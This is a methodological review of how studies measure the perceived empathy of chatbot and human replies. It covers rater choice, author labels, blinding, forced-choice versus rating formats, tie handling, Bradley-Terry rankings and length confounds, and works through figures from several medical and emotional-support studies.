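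A few medical studies have asked professionals and laypeople to rate the same replies. Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026), in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, did this for end-of-life care at a Japanese university hospital. They wrote three scenarios about intensive-care patients, with 15 questions that a patient or relative might ask. Each question received three answers: one written by an intensive-care physician, one written by ChatGPT running GPT-5, and one drafted by ChatGPT and revised by a different physician.

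Fifteen physicians, 15 nurses and 15 people from outside health care rated the empathy of all 45 answers from 1 to 5. They knew that the study compared different types of answer, but not which type each answer was. The table gives the median of the raters' average scores.

| Raters | Physician alone | ChatGPT alone | Physician revising ChatGPT's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians and nurses | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
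| Lay raters | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

Both groups clearly scored the revised drafts highest, but the comparison between ChatGPT and the physicians working alone is harder to interpret. In a statistical model that used every individual rating, ChatGPT scored 0.12 points higher than the physicians among the professionals (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.24) and 0.22 points higher among the lay raters (0.04 to 0.40). Because only the second interval excludes zero, a reader might conclude that only the lay raters found ChatGPT more empathic.

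That conclusion would be a mistake because the study is too small to show whether the groups disagreed about empathy. The two estimates differ by only 0.10 points, with a rough 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.32. Agreement within each group was also low, with a single-rater intraclass correlation of 0.28 in both.

The choice of raters mattered more for medical validity, which only the professionals rated. They scored ChatGPT's answers 0.17 points below the physicians' in the same kind of model. If Kokita and colleagues had recruited only laypeople, they would have found ChatGPT slightly ahead on empathy and missed this weakness. Both groups of raters had limits, since none of the professionals was a board-certified intensive-care specialist and the laypeople were not relatives of dying patients.

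*Doctor Versus Artificial Intelligence* (Ye, Zweck and colleagues, 2024), an older and smaller study that Ruben and colleagues summarize, found a clearer split between patients and specialists. Seventeen rheumatology patients and four rheumatologists rated answers to patients' questions. The patients rated the chatbot's answers about the same as the physicians' for comprehensiveness, readability and overall preference, but the specialists rated the chatbot's answers lower on all three. Four specialists are too few for a firm conclusion, and the chatbot is long out of date. Still, it makes sense that specialists would give lower ratings for comprehensiveness, because a patient can't easily notice that an answer has left out a side effect.

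### Hiding or changing the author's name

Blinding means not telling raters who or what wrote each reply. Without it, a rater who distrusts AI could mark down a good reply because a chatbot wrote it. Even when researchers remove giveaway phrases, raters may still recognize a chatbot's style. Kokita and colleagues blinded their raters but did not check whether the raters had guessed the source of each reply.

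A simple way to check the blinding is to ask raters, after they finish scoring, who they think wrote each reply. If half the replies came from a chatbot and raters are right about half the time, the blinding probably worked. If they are right 80% of the time, their scores may partly reflect what they think of chatbots. Correct guesses don't prove this, though, because a rater may guess "chatbot" because the reply seemed cold.

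Ruben and colleagues directly studied how beliefs about the author affect ratings by varying the label and the true author separately. They used questions and replies from the 2023 ChatGPT study. Each participant rated one reply, written by either a chatbot or a physician, from 1 to 5. The researchers told participants either the truth about the author or the opposite. The average empathy scores were as follows:

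| Actual author | Told "physician" | Told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

A main effect is the average effect of one factor across the levels of the other. Replies written by ChatGPT averaged (3.65 + 3.30) / 2 = 3.48 and those written by physicians averaged (2.58 + 2.33) / 2 = 2.46, so the main effect of the actual author was about 1.02. Replies labeled "physician" averaged 3.12 and those labeled "chatbot" averaged 2.82, so the main effect of the label was 0.30. Both effects were statistically significant.

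The "chatbot" label lowered ratings of ChatGPT's replies by 0.35 points and ratings of the physicians' replies by 0.25. The 0.10 difference was well within what chance could produce, so the researchers found no evidence of an interaction, in which the label's effect would depend on who had really written the reply. Participants seem to have marked down anything they believed a chatbot had written, including replies by physicians.

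The table also shows that the size of ChatGPT's lead depends on how the study labels the replies. ChatGPT leads by 0.97 or 1.07 points when both replies carry the same label, but by 3.30 − 2.58 = 0.72 points when both are labeled honestly. A company that quoted either of the larger figures would overstate the advantage that informed users in this experiment perceived.

The label changed ratings of trust by 0.36 points but ratings of information quality by only about 0.2. A researcher who finds that a label has little effect on perceived accuracy therefore can't assume the same for empathy.

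The scores in the table don't fit the paper's overall empathy averages. An overall average has to lie between the averages of its parts, but ChatGPT's 3.25 is below both of its scores in the table, and the physicians' 2.60 is above both of theirs. Ruben and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. ChatGPT is ahead in both sets of figures, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

### Participants who missed the label

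Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and kept 1,454 (59%) in the analysis. To be included, participants had to pass an attention check, summarize the patient's question accurately, and correctly say whether the researchers had attributed the reply to a physician or a chatbot. The last requirement matters because a label can't affect someone who didn't notice it.

But excluding people after random assignment can undo some of its benefit. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, and they stay similar only if the same kinds of people are excluded from each. Here the final groups included 978 participants who had read that a physician wrote the reply and only 476 who had read that a chatbot did. Ruben and colleagues don't say how many people they assigned to each group. If they assigned equal numbers, they kept about 79% of the "physician" groups and 38% of the "chatbot"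 groups.

One possible reason is that many people missed or disbelieved the chatbot label, perhaps because the instructions described a forum where patients put questions to doctors. Those who noticed and believed it might have been unusually attentive or interested in AI. In that case, the 0.30-point difference would be between two somewhat different groups of people as well as two labels. It may also overstate the label's average effect on ordinary readers. If the label lowers scores by 0.30 points among readers who notice it, and half don't notice, the average drop is only 0.15 points.

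The comparison between actual authors is safer. The final sample had 721 people who read ChatGPT's replies and 733 who read physicians' replies, so the exclusions were almost even between these two groups. A study with a check like this should report how many people failed it in each group and repeat the analysis with everyone included.

### How far a label can change the result

Other experiments have also found that a "human" label raises empathy scores. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described emotional situations and received AI-written replies labelled as either human or AI. They rated the replies labelled human as more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions after receiving them. The result held across different language models,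 reply lengths and delays. Participants were rating replies to their own situations, so the effect isn't limited to bystanders.

The effect came mainly from replies that emphasized sharing the person's feelings or caring about them. In the dog example, Reply A's "I am here whenever you want to talk" may therefore lose much of its value if the reader knows that a machine produced it, while Reply B's draft message to the manager would be just as usable.

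Rubin and colleagues also found lower ratings among participants who suspected, without any prompting, that AI had helped to write a "human" reply. This matters for blinded studies, because raters who aren't told the source of a reply may guess it. But the suspicion might not have caused the low ratings. Some participants may have suspected AI because the reply already seemed hollow.

Telling raters who wrote each reply does not always reverse their ranking. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 third-party raters. The raters found AI's replies more compassionate than those of selected human writers, even when they knew who had written each one. They also rated AI's replies above those of trained crisis responders. Third-party raters can evidently dislike the idea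 of an AI author and still score its text higher.

### Rating a reply highly and choosing someone else

A high rating doesn't show that a person would have asked for the reply. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose the source of the reply. In one scenario, participants imagined going to tell their father how much they cared about him and finding that he had died in his sleep. They then chose between two decks of cards, marked "HUMAN" and "AI", and received a reply that actually came from that source.

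In the first study, 152 people each chose 20 times between a human reply and an AI reply. Five undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, and GPT-4o wrote the others. The second study repeated the experiment with 196 students. The third, with 195 students, used stronger human replies, some of them written by crisis responders, and the fourth dealt with participants' own experiences. Participants chose human replies significantly more often, but they rated the AI replies as better and said the AI replies made them feel more heard. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox".

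The two findings are compatible if people want something from a human that isn't in the text. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger describes the idea that making an effort to empathize with someone shows that they matter to you. However, participants rated AI's replies as having taken more effort, which complicates this explanation. Wenger says it is unclear whether they really perceived effort or answered as though the AI were a person. Cameron suggests that people might accept a less empathic reply from someone who knows them well.

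The design may also explain this. Participants rated an AI reply only after choosing the AI deck, so people who were open to AI contributed more of those ratings, and those most averse to it may have contributed none. To find out how the most averse would have rated AI replies, researchers have to assign some participants a partner instead of letting them choose.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned them a partner at random, told them truthfully which kind it was, and let them chat for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The AI and the human listeners received the same instructions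 to be supportive and empathic.

The analysis covered 944 people. Among those who had chosen AI, the 358 who got an AI rated their partner's empathy 0.72 points higher than the 258 who got a human did. They were also 1.22 points more satisfied, on a scale from 1 to 7. Among those who had chosen a human, the 171 who got an AI did not rate their partner's empathy significantly higher than the 157 who got a human did.

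The paper's title is slightly overstated, since people who had wanted a human were still 0.52 points more satisfied with the AI. The groups of these people were also smaller, so the experiments could have missed a modest difference in empathy. And the AI wrote about 57 words per message while the human listeners wrote about 15, so the conditions differed in message length as well as in the kind of partner.

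An LLM judge found no difference in empathy between the AI's messages to people who had chosen AI and its messages to people who had not, but those who had chosen AI gave higher ratings. If the judge was right, a third-party rater who saw only the transcripts would have missed the difference in how the two groups experienced the messages. However, Shi and colleagues randomized whether people talked to an AI or a human, not which they preferred. People who chose AI already believed that it was much less judgmental than a human, and this belief, rather than getting their choice, may explain their higher ratings.

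Most participants in these experiments chose AI, 70% in one and 63% in the other, whereas those in the studies by Wenger and colleagues preferred humans. Shi and colleagues suspect that a live conversation with a stranger made people more worried about being judged. They also ran a four-week study with OpenAI in which "human" could mean a friend or a therapist. At the start, 82.1% of the 981 participants picked a human for talking about personal issues and 25.4% picked a chatbot; some picked both. Researchers who claim that people prefer human empathy should therefore specify which humans were available.

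Preferences can also change quickly. After the five-minute chats, 70.1% of people who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Researchers should record how much experience their raters have with chatbots, because regular users may give different answers from newcomers.

### What recipients know and bystanders don't

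In *SENSE-7* (2025), by Suh, Le and colleagues, participants rated replies to their own messages. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company used a chatbot whenever they needed help, and then labeled the empathy of every reply. They had 695 conversations about information tasks, work issues and personal problems. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the chatbots' scores are of historical interest, but the participants' comments explain a lot about why bystanders and recipients can disagree.

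Some participants had expectations they never stated. One marked a reply down for not including videos, although they hadn't asked for any. Another typed "simple steps to adopt", meaning a leadership style, and got advice about adopting a child. An outside rater who saw only the text might have found that advice considerate.

Other comments were about details a bystander could easily miss. One participant, worried about their dog's behavior, had mentioned cutting walks short, and wrote that the chatbot's later reference to this "made me feel heard". Another described guilt and heartbreak over suing their sister. The chatbot said it couldn't help and suggested a mental health professional or a trusted person. The participant described this as a cry for help "met with 'I can't help you'", though a clinician might approve of the referral.

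Participants could also mark empathy as not applicable, and they considered it relevant to only 45.9% of the replies. When third-party raters lack this option, their averages may include many replies to people who weren't looking for empathy.

Conversations with at least one reply that the participant had labeled "poor" or "very poor" received overall empathy ratings about 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale, after adjustment for the model, the topic and the person's characteristics. Researchers can't detect this effect if they show raters one reply at a time. The order of the questions may have enlarged it, however, because participants labeled each reply just before they gave their overall rating, when the bad one was still fresh in mind.

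Suh and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to predict the participants' ratings from the conversations. It chose the right level, out of five, 48.7% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time, and always answering "very good" would have been right 47% of the time, because that share of the conversations belonged to the top level. GPT-4o's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the participants' ratings, so the transcripts contained some information about how people had felt, but GPT-4o could recover only part of it.

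Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Empathy*, found an even weaker match. They analyzed 155 conversations in which crowdworkers discussed a news article with another person or with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the empathy of human partners at 5.42 on average and that of chatbots at 4.04. Yet in the subset of the data where participants also rated the conversation itself, they rated conversations with chatbots higher. They felt about equally close to both kinds of partner.

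The empathy scores were probably low partly because the question asked whether the partner had "genuine empathy" and the chatbot's messages began with "Bot:". Someone who believes that no machine can have genuine empathy would give a low score however kind the messages were. Every participant who talked to a chatbot saw the label, so the study can't show how much of the gap it caused.

The label probably doesn't explain the whole difference. GPT-4o rated the same conversations without being told which partners were chatbots, and it also scored humans higher, 4.98 to 4.10. It may have recognized some chatbots from their style, since it identified the type of partner correctly 61% of the time. But its scores for individual chatbots correlated at only 0.06 with those of the people who had talked to them. An LLM judge or a panel of bystanders can reproduce the average difference between two groups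 and still be almost useless for identifying which conversations went well.

### Matching the raters and the label to the claim

The argument for blinding is that it isolates the text. If a developer changes a model and wants to know whether its replies now read as more caring, raters' beliefs about AI only add noise, so blinded raters are the better choice. When a study compares a chatbot with humans, blinding also keeps raters from rewarding or punishing a reply because of its author.

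The argument for telling raters which replies came from a chatbot is that people normally know when they are using one. A blinded study may show that a text comforts readers who don't know its source, but a company can't promise the same comfort to users who do know. However, if raters see accurate labels and prefer the human replies, researchers can't tell whether the wording or the labels caused the preference.

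| Claim | Suitable raters | What to tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readers find one reply more empathic than another | Lay third-party raters | Nothing about the author |
| The advice is accurate and safe | Specialists in the subject | Nothing about the author |
| Users feel understood by the chatbot | Recipients with real concerns of their own | That it is a chatbot |
| Knowing that AI wrote a reply lowers its rating | The group the claim is about | A randomly assigned label on identical text |
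| People would choose the chatbot for support | People who need support and have realistic alternatives | What each option is, before they choose |
| A new version scores higher than the last one | An LLM judge that researchers have checked against the relevant people | Nothing about the version |

Researchers who want to make more than one of these claims can combine designs, for example by showing half the raters an honest label and the other half no label, then reporting both results. This avoids deceiving anyone, but raters without a label will make their own guesses, so the comparison may understate the label's effect. The crossed design that Ruben and colleagues used gives a cleaner estimate but requires telling some participants something false, which may be unacceptable when recipients are in real distress.

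## Rating each reply or choosing between two

The same raters can seem to favor different replies depending on how researchers ask for their opinions. Suppose ten people read both replies to the message about the dog. Six think Reply B is slightly better, two think the replies are equally good, and two find B so brisk that they much prefer Reply A. If they scored each reply from 1 to 5, the results might look like this:

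| Raters | Score for Reply A | Score for Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Four raters | 4 | 5 |
| Two raters | 3 | 4 |
| Two raters | 4 | 4 |
| One rater | 5 | 1 |
| One rater | 5 | 2 |

Reply A has the higher average score, 4.0 to 3.9. But if the researchers had asked which reply was better, B would have won by six votes to two, with two people undecided. Both results are correct. They differ because the average, unlike a vote, gives more weight to people with strong opinions.

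### Rating one reply at a time

Scoring each reply separately can show whether it is good, not only whether it is better than another. But it can hide small preferences, because a rater who slightly prefers one reply may still give both the same score.

People's use of a rating scale is known to drift. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) found that crowdworkers' scores for chatbots depended heavily on the day they gave them, perhaps because different people were working on different days. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) notes that the same rater may also give different scores depending on their mood. A rater may also judge later replies against the first one they saw.

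Suppose a company's chatbot has an average rating of 3.8 in March and a new version averages 4.1 in June. The new version may be better, or the June raters may have been more generous. To rule out the second explanation, the company would have to collect ratings of both versions in June, mixed together. Smith and colleagues similarly collected ratings of all four of their chatbots at the same time.

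### Forcing a choice

Drift matters less in a forced choice, where the rater usually sees the two replies side by side, because a strict rater and a generous one can make the same choice. But the choice doesn't show whether either reply was acceptable or how much better the preferred one was. The rater has to choose one even if the first reply tells the grieving user to buy another dog and the second tells them to stop crying and go to work.

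Some raters favor a position, such as the reply on the left. If 20 of 100 raters always choose the left-hand reply and 75% of the other 80 choose Reply B, B's preference rate is 80% when B is always on the left and 60% when B is always on the right. Randomizing the order removes the advantage of either position and gives a rate of about 70%, which is still lower than the 75% among raters who were paying attention to the replies.

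Seeing two replies side by side also changes how raters judge each one. A reply that seems kind on its own might seem cold next to one with five sentences of sympathy. A user who receives only one reply doesn't see this contrast, so raters' choices may exaggerate a difference that the user would hardly notice.

Forced choice also hides indifference. Suppose 30 of 100 raters prefer A, 30 prefer B, and 40 have no preference. If those 40 choose at random, A will get close to 50%. If A is longer and all 40 pick the longer reply, A gets 70%, and the study appears to have found a clear preference for A's emotional tone.

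### Adding ties, degrees or more replies

Allowing ties lets indifferent raters say so, although some may use the option to avoid a difficult decision. A tie also doesn't show whether both replies were good or both were bad. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, separated these cases by offering "Both Good" and "Both Bad". Raters had to submit this overall choice before they saw more detailed questions and couldn't change it afterward, which kept them from adjusting it to match their later answers.

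With a graded preference, raters say how much better the winner is. For example, *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) gives an LLM judge five options: the first output is significantly better or slightly better, the two are about the same, or the second is slightly or significantly better. In the dog example, this would show that most people slightly preferred B while two strongly preferred A. It wouldn't show whether either reply was good enough to send, and raters may differ on how much better a reply must be to count as "significantly" rather than "slightly" better.

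In a ranking, the rater puts three or more replies in order. Ranking four replies produces six pairwise results, so it can save time when there are many systems to compare. But those six results come from a single reading by one person, so researchers shouldn't count them as six independent judgments. An ordinary ranking also doesn't show how far apart the replies are. The top reply may be much better than the second or almost identical to it. Raters can partly fix this by also recording how much better or worse each reply is relative to the others. Mehri and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters agreed more when they did this than when they used ordinary rating scales.

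### Three preference rates from HEART

The rule for ties changes the preference rate in *HEART* (2026), as it does in the EmoStance study. Researchers at three universities and Hippocratic AI, a company that develops voice agents for healthcare, built this benchmark to compare emotional support from people and language models. They used 300 dialogue histories, each ending where a supporter would speak next. Of these, 280 came from conversations in which one crowdworker described a stressful situation and another offered support. A language model produced the other 20 by rewriting existing conversations to make the person seeking help angry or resistant.

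Twelve people wrote the 900 human replies, three for each history. Sixteen language models also answered each history. Both the people and the models had instructions to write one to three sentences, which limited the differences in length.

Fifteen annotators then compared the replies two at a time without knowing who had written them. They made 42,000 comparisons, or at least 2,800 each on average. They had to choose the message that best continued the conversation in a natural and empathic way, and explain their choice.

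When one reply came from a person and the other from a model, the annotators preferred the model's in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%. The remaining 17.4% were ties. These figures give three different preference rates for the models:

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Models' preference rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep ties in the total | 46.8 / 100 | 46.8% |
| Count each tie as half a win | 46.8 + 17.4 / 2 | 55.5% |
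| Drop ties | 46.8 / (46.8 + 35.8) | 56.7% |

Annotators preferred the models' replies to the people's more often than the reverse under all three rules. But the claim that they preferred the model's reply "most of the time" is true only if the researchers split or drop the ties. Publishing all three original percentages is the clearest solution because it lets readers do the calculation themselves.

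Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, drops ties to create a best case for detecting a difference between two systems. Lee finds that ties are more common when the systems are close, and that counting ties instead of dropping them makes the estimated difference smaller. In HEART, the models' lead over an even split falls from 6.7 percentage points to 5.5 when ties count as half a win.

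It isn't clear how the annotators could declare a tie. According to the paper's methods section, judges had to choose a winner and could not declare ties. Perhaps this rule applied only to the LLM judges, which also evaluated the replies, while the annotators' five-point preference scale had a neutral midpoint. The paper also describes the annotators inconsistently, mostly as 15 people who had not seen the scoring rubric, but in one diagram as eight people using it.

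The 46.8% also combines models of very different quality, so it doesn't describe any one of them. Readers need the paper's ranking to see which models did best, and that ranking depends on a statistical model.

### Turning choices into a ranking

The Bradley-Terry model gives each system a single number for its strength. The chance that a rater prefers system i to system j is:

P(i beats j) = strength of i / (strength of i + strength of j)

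Suppose raters compare three chatbots, X, Y and Z. They choose X over Y in 60 of 90 comparisons, and Y over Z in another 60 of 90. Under the model, X is twice as strong as Y, and Y twice as strong as Z, so their strengths could be 4, 2 and 1. The model then predicts that X would beat Z in 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, of comparisons, even if nobody has compared them directly. This is useful when there are too many systems to test every pair. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) explains that the basic model covers only two outcomes, so researchers have to decide what to do with ties before they use it.

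Many leaderboards convert the strengths to the scale of Elo ratings, which chess players use:

difference in rating = 400 × log₁₀(ratio of strengths)

A system that is twice as strong as another therefore gets about 120 more points. If Y has a rating of 1500, X has about 1620 and Z about 1380. The original Elo method gives recent results more weight, while Bradley-Terry treats all comparisons equally. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), the public leaderboard LMArena uses Bradley-Terry and takes only its range of scores from Elo. HEART does the same, with an average rating of 1500.

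HEART's table ranks GPT-5 first with 1611.8 points, followed by Hippocratic AI's own model, Polaris 4.0, with 1604.0. A row called "Best Human" is ninth with 1510.0. HEART says in one passage that these ratings come from the annotators' choices, but in another it describes the same table as showing results from LLM judges. The table also gives each system's overall win rate, which does come from LLM judges.

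These two columns are inconsistent. A rating of 1611.8 implies that GPT-5 would win about 66% of comparisons with an average system, but the table gives its win rate as 85.9%. Even against the lowest-rated entry, rated 1343.1, its expected win rate would be only about 82%. The ratings and win rates may be inconsistent because they came from different judges. Until the researchers clarify this, the table is weak evidence that people prefer GPT-5's replies to those of the best human writers. The 46.8% result doesn't have this problem, since the paper clearly attributes it to human raters.

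Bradley-Terry also assumes that one ordering of the systems, from strongest to weakest, applies to everyone. Suppose raters in the earlier example did compare X with Z, and Z won 60 times out of 90. X would then beat Y, Y would beat Z, and Z would beat X. Each chatbot would have 90 wins and 90 losses, so the model would give all three the same strength. It would predict an even split for every pair, although raters preferred one chatbot by two to one in each.

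Majority preferences can form a circle even if each rater is consistent. If a third of the raters rank the chatbots X, Y, Z, another third Y, Z, X, and the rest Z, X, Y, then two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X.

### Opposite tastes

A preference rate of 50% can hide strong disagreement. If 50 of 100 raters want comfort and always choose Reply A, while the other 50 want practical help and always choose Reply B, the rate is 50%, about what it would be if all 100 chose at random. A company therefore can't conclude from a 50% rate alone that raters find the two styles interchangeable.

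To tell whether raters are guessing or have opposite tastes, researchers can ask each rater to judge several pairs of replies from the same two systems. With 20 pairs, about 96% of raters who are guessing will choose the first system between 6 and 14 times. If raters have opposite tastes, many will choose it almost every time or almost never. Allowing ties also helps, because raters with no preference can say so.

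Opposite tastes also make preference rates other than 50% misleading. If 60 raters want comfort and 40 want practical help, the comforting Reply A gets a preference rate of 60%. The 40 raters consistently prefer practical help, but the rate looks like a mild preference that most people share.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six language models, a to f. In one population, 60% of people rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse order. In another, there are ten different rankings, but everyone's favorite is a, b or c. Both populations produce the same results in every pairwise comparison, so Bradley-Terry ranks the models in alphabetical order for both. The top three include everyone's favorite in the second population, but they are the three models that 40% of the first population like least.

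Haghtalab and colleagues propose a ranking method that gives large minorities a fair chance of finding a model they like near the top. In tests using LMArena data, it did this better than the standard ranking. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) also argues that one overall ranking can hide opposing preferences. For emotional support, a simpler first step would be to ask raters what they think the user wants and report a separate preference rate for each answer to that question.

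### Choices become more consistent as the gap widens

The preference rate should rise when one option is clearly better. Kumar and colleagues tested this in a follow-up to their 2026 Lend an Ear experiment. They used practice conversations that an LLM judge had already scored on the six Lend an Ear questions. They selected 150 to cover a wide range of quality, with 30 from each of five scenarios, such as losing a job or a parent.

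The researchers then showed each of 150 untrained raters ten pairs of conversations, for a total of 1,500 comparisons. Both conversations in a pair dealt with the same kind of trouble, and the researchers randomized which one appeared on the left. For each pair, the raters answered the question "Which conversation would make someone sharing a trouble feel more heard?"

When the LLM judge's scores for two conversations differed by one point, raters chose the higher-scored one 51% of the time, almost exactly chance. They chose it 73% of the time when the gap was five points and 93% when it was ten. A curve the researchers fitted to all the comparisons rises more slowly, to 65% at five points and 79% at ten. In both sets of figures, raters agreed with the judge more often as the gap grew, but the size of the effect is less certain than the 93% suggests.

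The main result of the original experiment was that the AI coach raised participants' scores by an average of 2.9 points. Kumar and colleagues say that this corresponds to raters preferring the later conversation about two-thirds of the time, but their fitted curve gives only about 58% for a gap of that size.

The 51% result is also hard to interpret because forced choice can't distinguish between two possible explanations. Raters may have seen no difference between conversations one point apart, or they may have seen differences that the LLM judge's score didn't reflect and disagreed about which mattered. Two good chatbots may be only about one point apart, whereas the conversations in this experiment ranged from very poor to very good. The supporters in those conversations were people, so the curve might look different for chatbots.

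The researchers used a Bradley-Terry model to rank the conversations by the raters' choices. This ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the LLM judge's scores and 0.85 with a ranking based on the judge's own choices between pairs. An LLM judge may predict people's choices better when it chooses between pairs than when it gives scores, though the large number of choices it made here (50,000) probably helped.

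### Which formats detect a difference

Researchers have sometimes used several evaluation formats on the same chatbots to see which would reveal a difference. The two studies below are from 2022, so their chatbots are out of date, but their findings about the formats are still useful.

Smith and colleagues compared BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook's AI researchers, with three variants. Crowdworkers chose between two replies at every turn of a conversation, chose between two whole conversations, or rated a single chatbot. To compare the formats, the researchers calculated how often BlenderBot's ratings would beat each variant's. The table shows how often BlenderBot won on questions about overall preference.

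| BlenderBot's opponent | Choice at each turn | Choice between conversations | Rating at each turn | Rating of whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model with no minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Much smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Same model before it learned from dialogues | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No format was best for all three comparisons. Side-by-side choices showed by far the largest difference when the chatbots' replies differed in length, possibly because readers could immediately see which was longer. Choosing at each turn worked best for the comparison with the model that had not learned from dialogues, whose replies often made little sense in context. Ratings did slightly better for the comparison with the smaller model.

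The figures also depend on whether the researchers counted conversations or turns. The 93% is the share of conversations in which BlenderBot won more turns than its opponent. When Smith and colleagues counted individual turns, it won 82% of them.

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) introduced another format, ABC-Eval. Raters mark whether each of the chatbot's turns in a conversation shows a particular behavior, such as responding appropriately to an emotion or misunderstanding it. The researchers compared this format with ratings and side-by-side choices on 400 conversations between students and four chatbots. The raters had not taken part in the conversations, and in the side-by-side comparisons they could answer "neither" if they couldn't tell which was better.

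Four chatbots make six pairs. For understanding emotions, side-by-side choices showed no statistically significant difference in any pair. Ratings of individual turns showed a significant difference in one pair, and ratings of whole conversations showed one in three pairs. When raters marked appropriate emotional responses, three pairs differed significantly, and when they marked inappropriate ones, five did. Raters may find it easier to recognize an emotional mistake than to judge how well a whole conversation went.

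Choices did poorly partly because the test was small. With 32 comparisons for each pair of chatbots, one chatbot would have needed to win 23 (72%) for a significant result, even if there were no ties. The task was also harder than choosing between two replies to the same message, because raters had to compare two conversations on different topics, each about 30 turns long. The study is therefore better evidence against comparing long, unrelated conversations than against forced choice in general.

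The more detailed formats took longer. Raters needed about 2.8 minutes to rate a whole conversation and 4.4 minutes for a side-by-side comparison, but 15.2 minutes to mark the final set of behaviors and 19.9 minutes to rate every turn.

Newer comparisons of formats have often tested LLM judges instead of people. In *WebDevJudge* (2025), models judged web development work more accurately when they compared two results than when they graded one at a time. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that GPT-4o was more accurate with a two-way choice but better calibrated with a five-level preference, meaning the strength of its preference was a better guide to how likely it was to be right. The two settings also differed in whether the model reasoned before answering. Neither study shows which format is best when people judge emotional support.

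### Choosing a format

Raters should score each reply when the question is whether replies are good enough, and choose between two when the question is which one people prefer. A company that wants to say its chatbot responds appropriately to grieving users should use a rating scale that describes what each score means, and report how many replies scored badly as well as the average. Winning 80% of comparisons with a poor chatbot wouldn't support that claim.

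To claim that a new version is better than the old one, the company should show raters both versions' replies to the same message in random order. It should let raters answer "both good" or "both bad" and report the share of each answer. Making raters pick one reply is reasonable when researchers want to detect even a faint preference, but they need graded preferences or ratings to claim that raters noticed an important difference.

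Yes-or-no questions about each reply are best for claims about a particular fault, such as dismissing someone's feelings. Pairwise choices and a Bradley-Terry model are practical for ranking many systems, provided the researchers check whether different groups of raters would rank the systems differently.

A study can also use both formats, as the 2023 ChatGPT study did. If the ratings and preferences conflict, as they did when the ten raters judged the replies about the dog, the researchers should report both and look at who gave the extreme scores.

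## Separating emotional fit from length and fluency

If Reply A is 27 words longer than Reply B and raters find it more empathic, the extra length may be partly why. Researchers can test this by editing the replies' length before anyone rates them, or they can adjust the scores for length afterward.

### How length and polish raise an empathy score

A long reply from a person suggests effort, and raters may give a chatbot credit for length on the same basis, though it can produce 200 words almost as easily as 20. Fluency also helps a reply's rating, because a rater in a hurry may overlook the one kind phrase in a clumsy message.

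Polished writing can also raise all of a reply's scores at once, because one good impression can lead raters to score unrelated qualities higher (the halo effect). This may be why the empathy and relevance scores for EmpatheticDialogues were so close.

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) tested what raters penalize by showing crowdworkers, experts and language models machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Readers notice bad grammar immediately, but they have to know the subject to notice a factual error. Emotional mistakes may also be easy to miss, since a rater has to think about the person's situation to see them.

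Asking raters about each quality separately may not be enough to keep length and fluency from affecting their judgments of emotional fit. When Wu and Aji asked about qualities separately, the language models' judgments improved significantly but the crowdworkers' did not.

### When length is part of the support

Whether length is a confound depends on the claim. If a company says that readers find its chatbot's replies more empathic, length is part of what readers are judging. If it says that the chatbot has a better sense of what people are feeling, length could explain the scores even if the chatbot has no such ability. In the 2023 ChatGPT study, the chatbot wrote about four times as many words as the physicians, so the results support the first claim much better than the second.

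A more supportive reply may also need to be longer. Acknowledging the user's missed work as well as the dog's death takes another sentence, and that sentence may be what helps. Repeating the condolences would make the reply just as long but would probably add much less support.

### Brief replies about breast reconstruction

In *Comparing Provider and ChatGPT Responses to Breast Reconstruction Patient Questions*, Soroudi, Gozali and colleagues (2024) compared how plastic surgeons, advanced practice providers and two early versions of ChatGPT answered ten questions from patients' messages. They asked the chatbots for both brief and full replies. Medical students scored the empathy of each reply from 1 to 5. The chatbots' replies averaged 2.9 with both lengths combined, and the clinicians' averaged 2.0.

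*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* reports that the chatbot's full replies scored significantly higher than the clinicians', but its brief ones did not (p = .125). A p-value of .125 means that if there were really no difference, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur about one time in eight. That is too often to rule out chance, but it doesn't show that the gap is zero, so the result doesn't establish that the chatbot's advantage came only from length.

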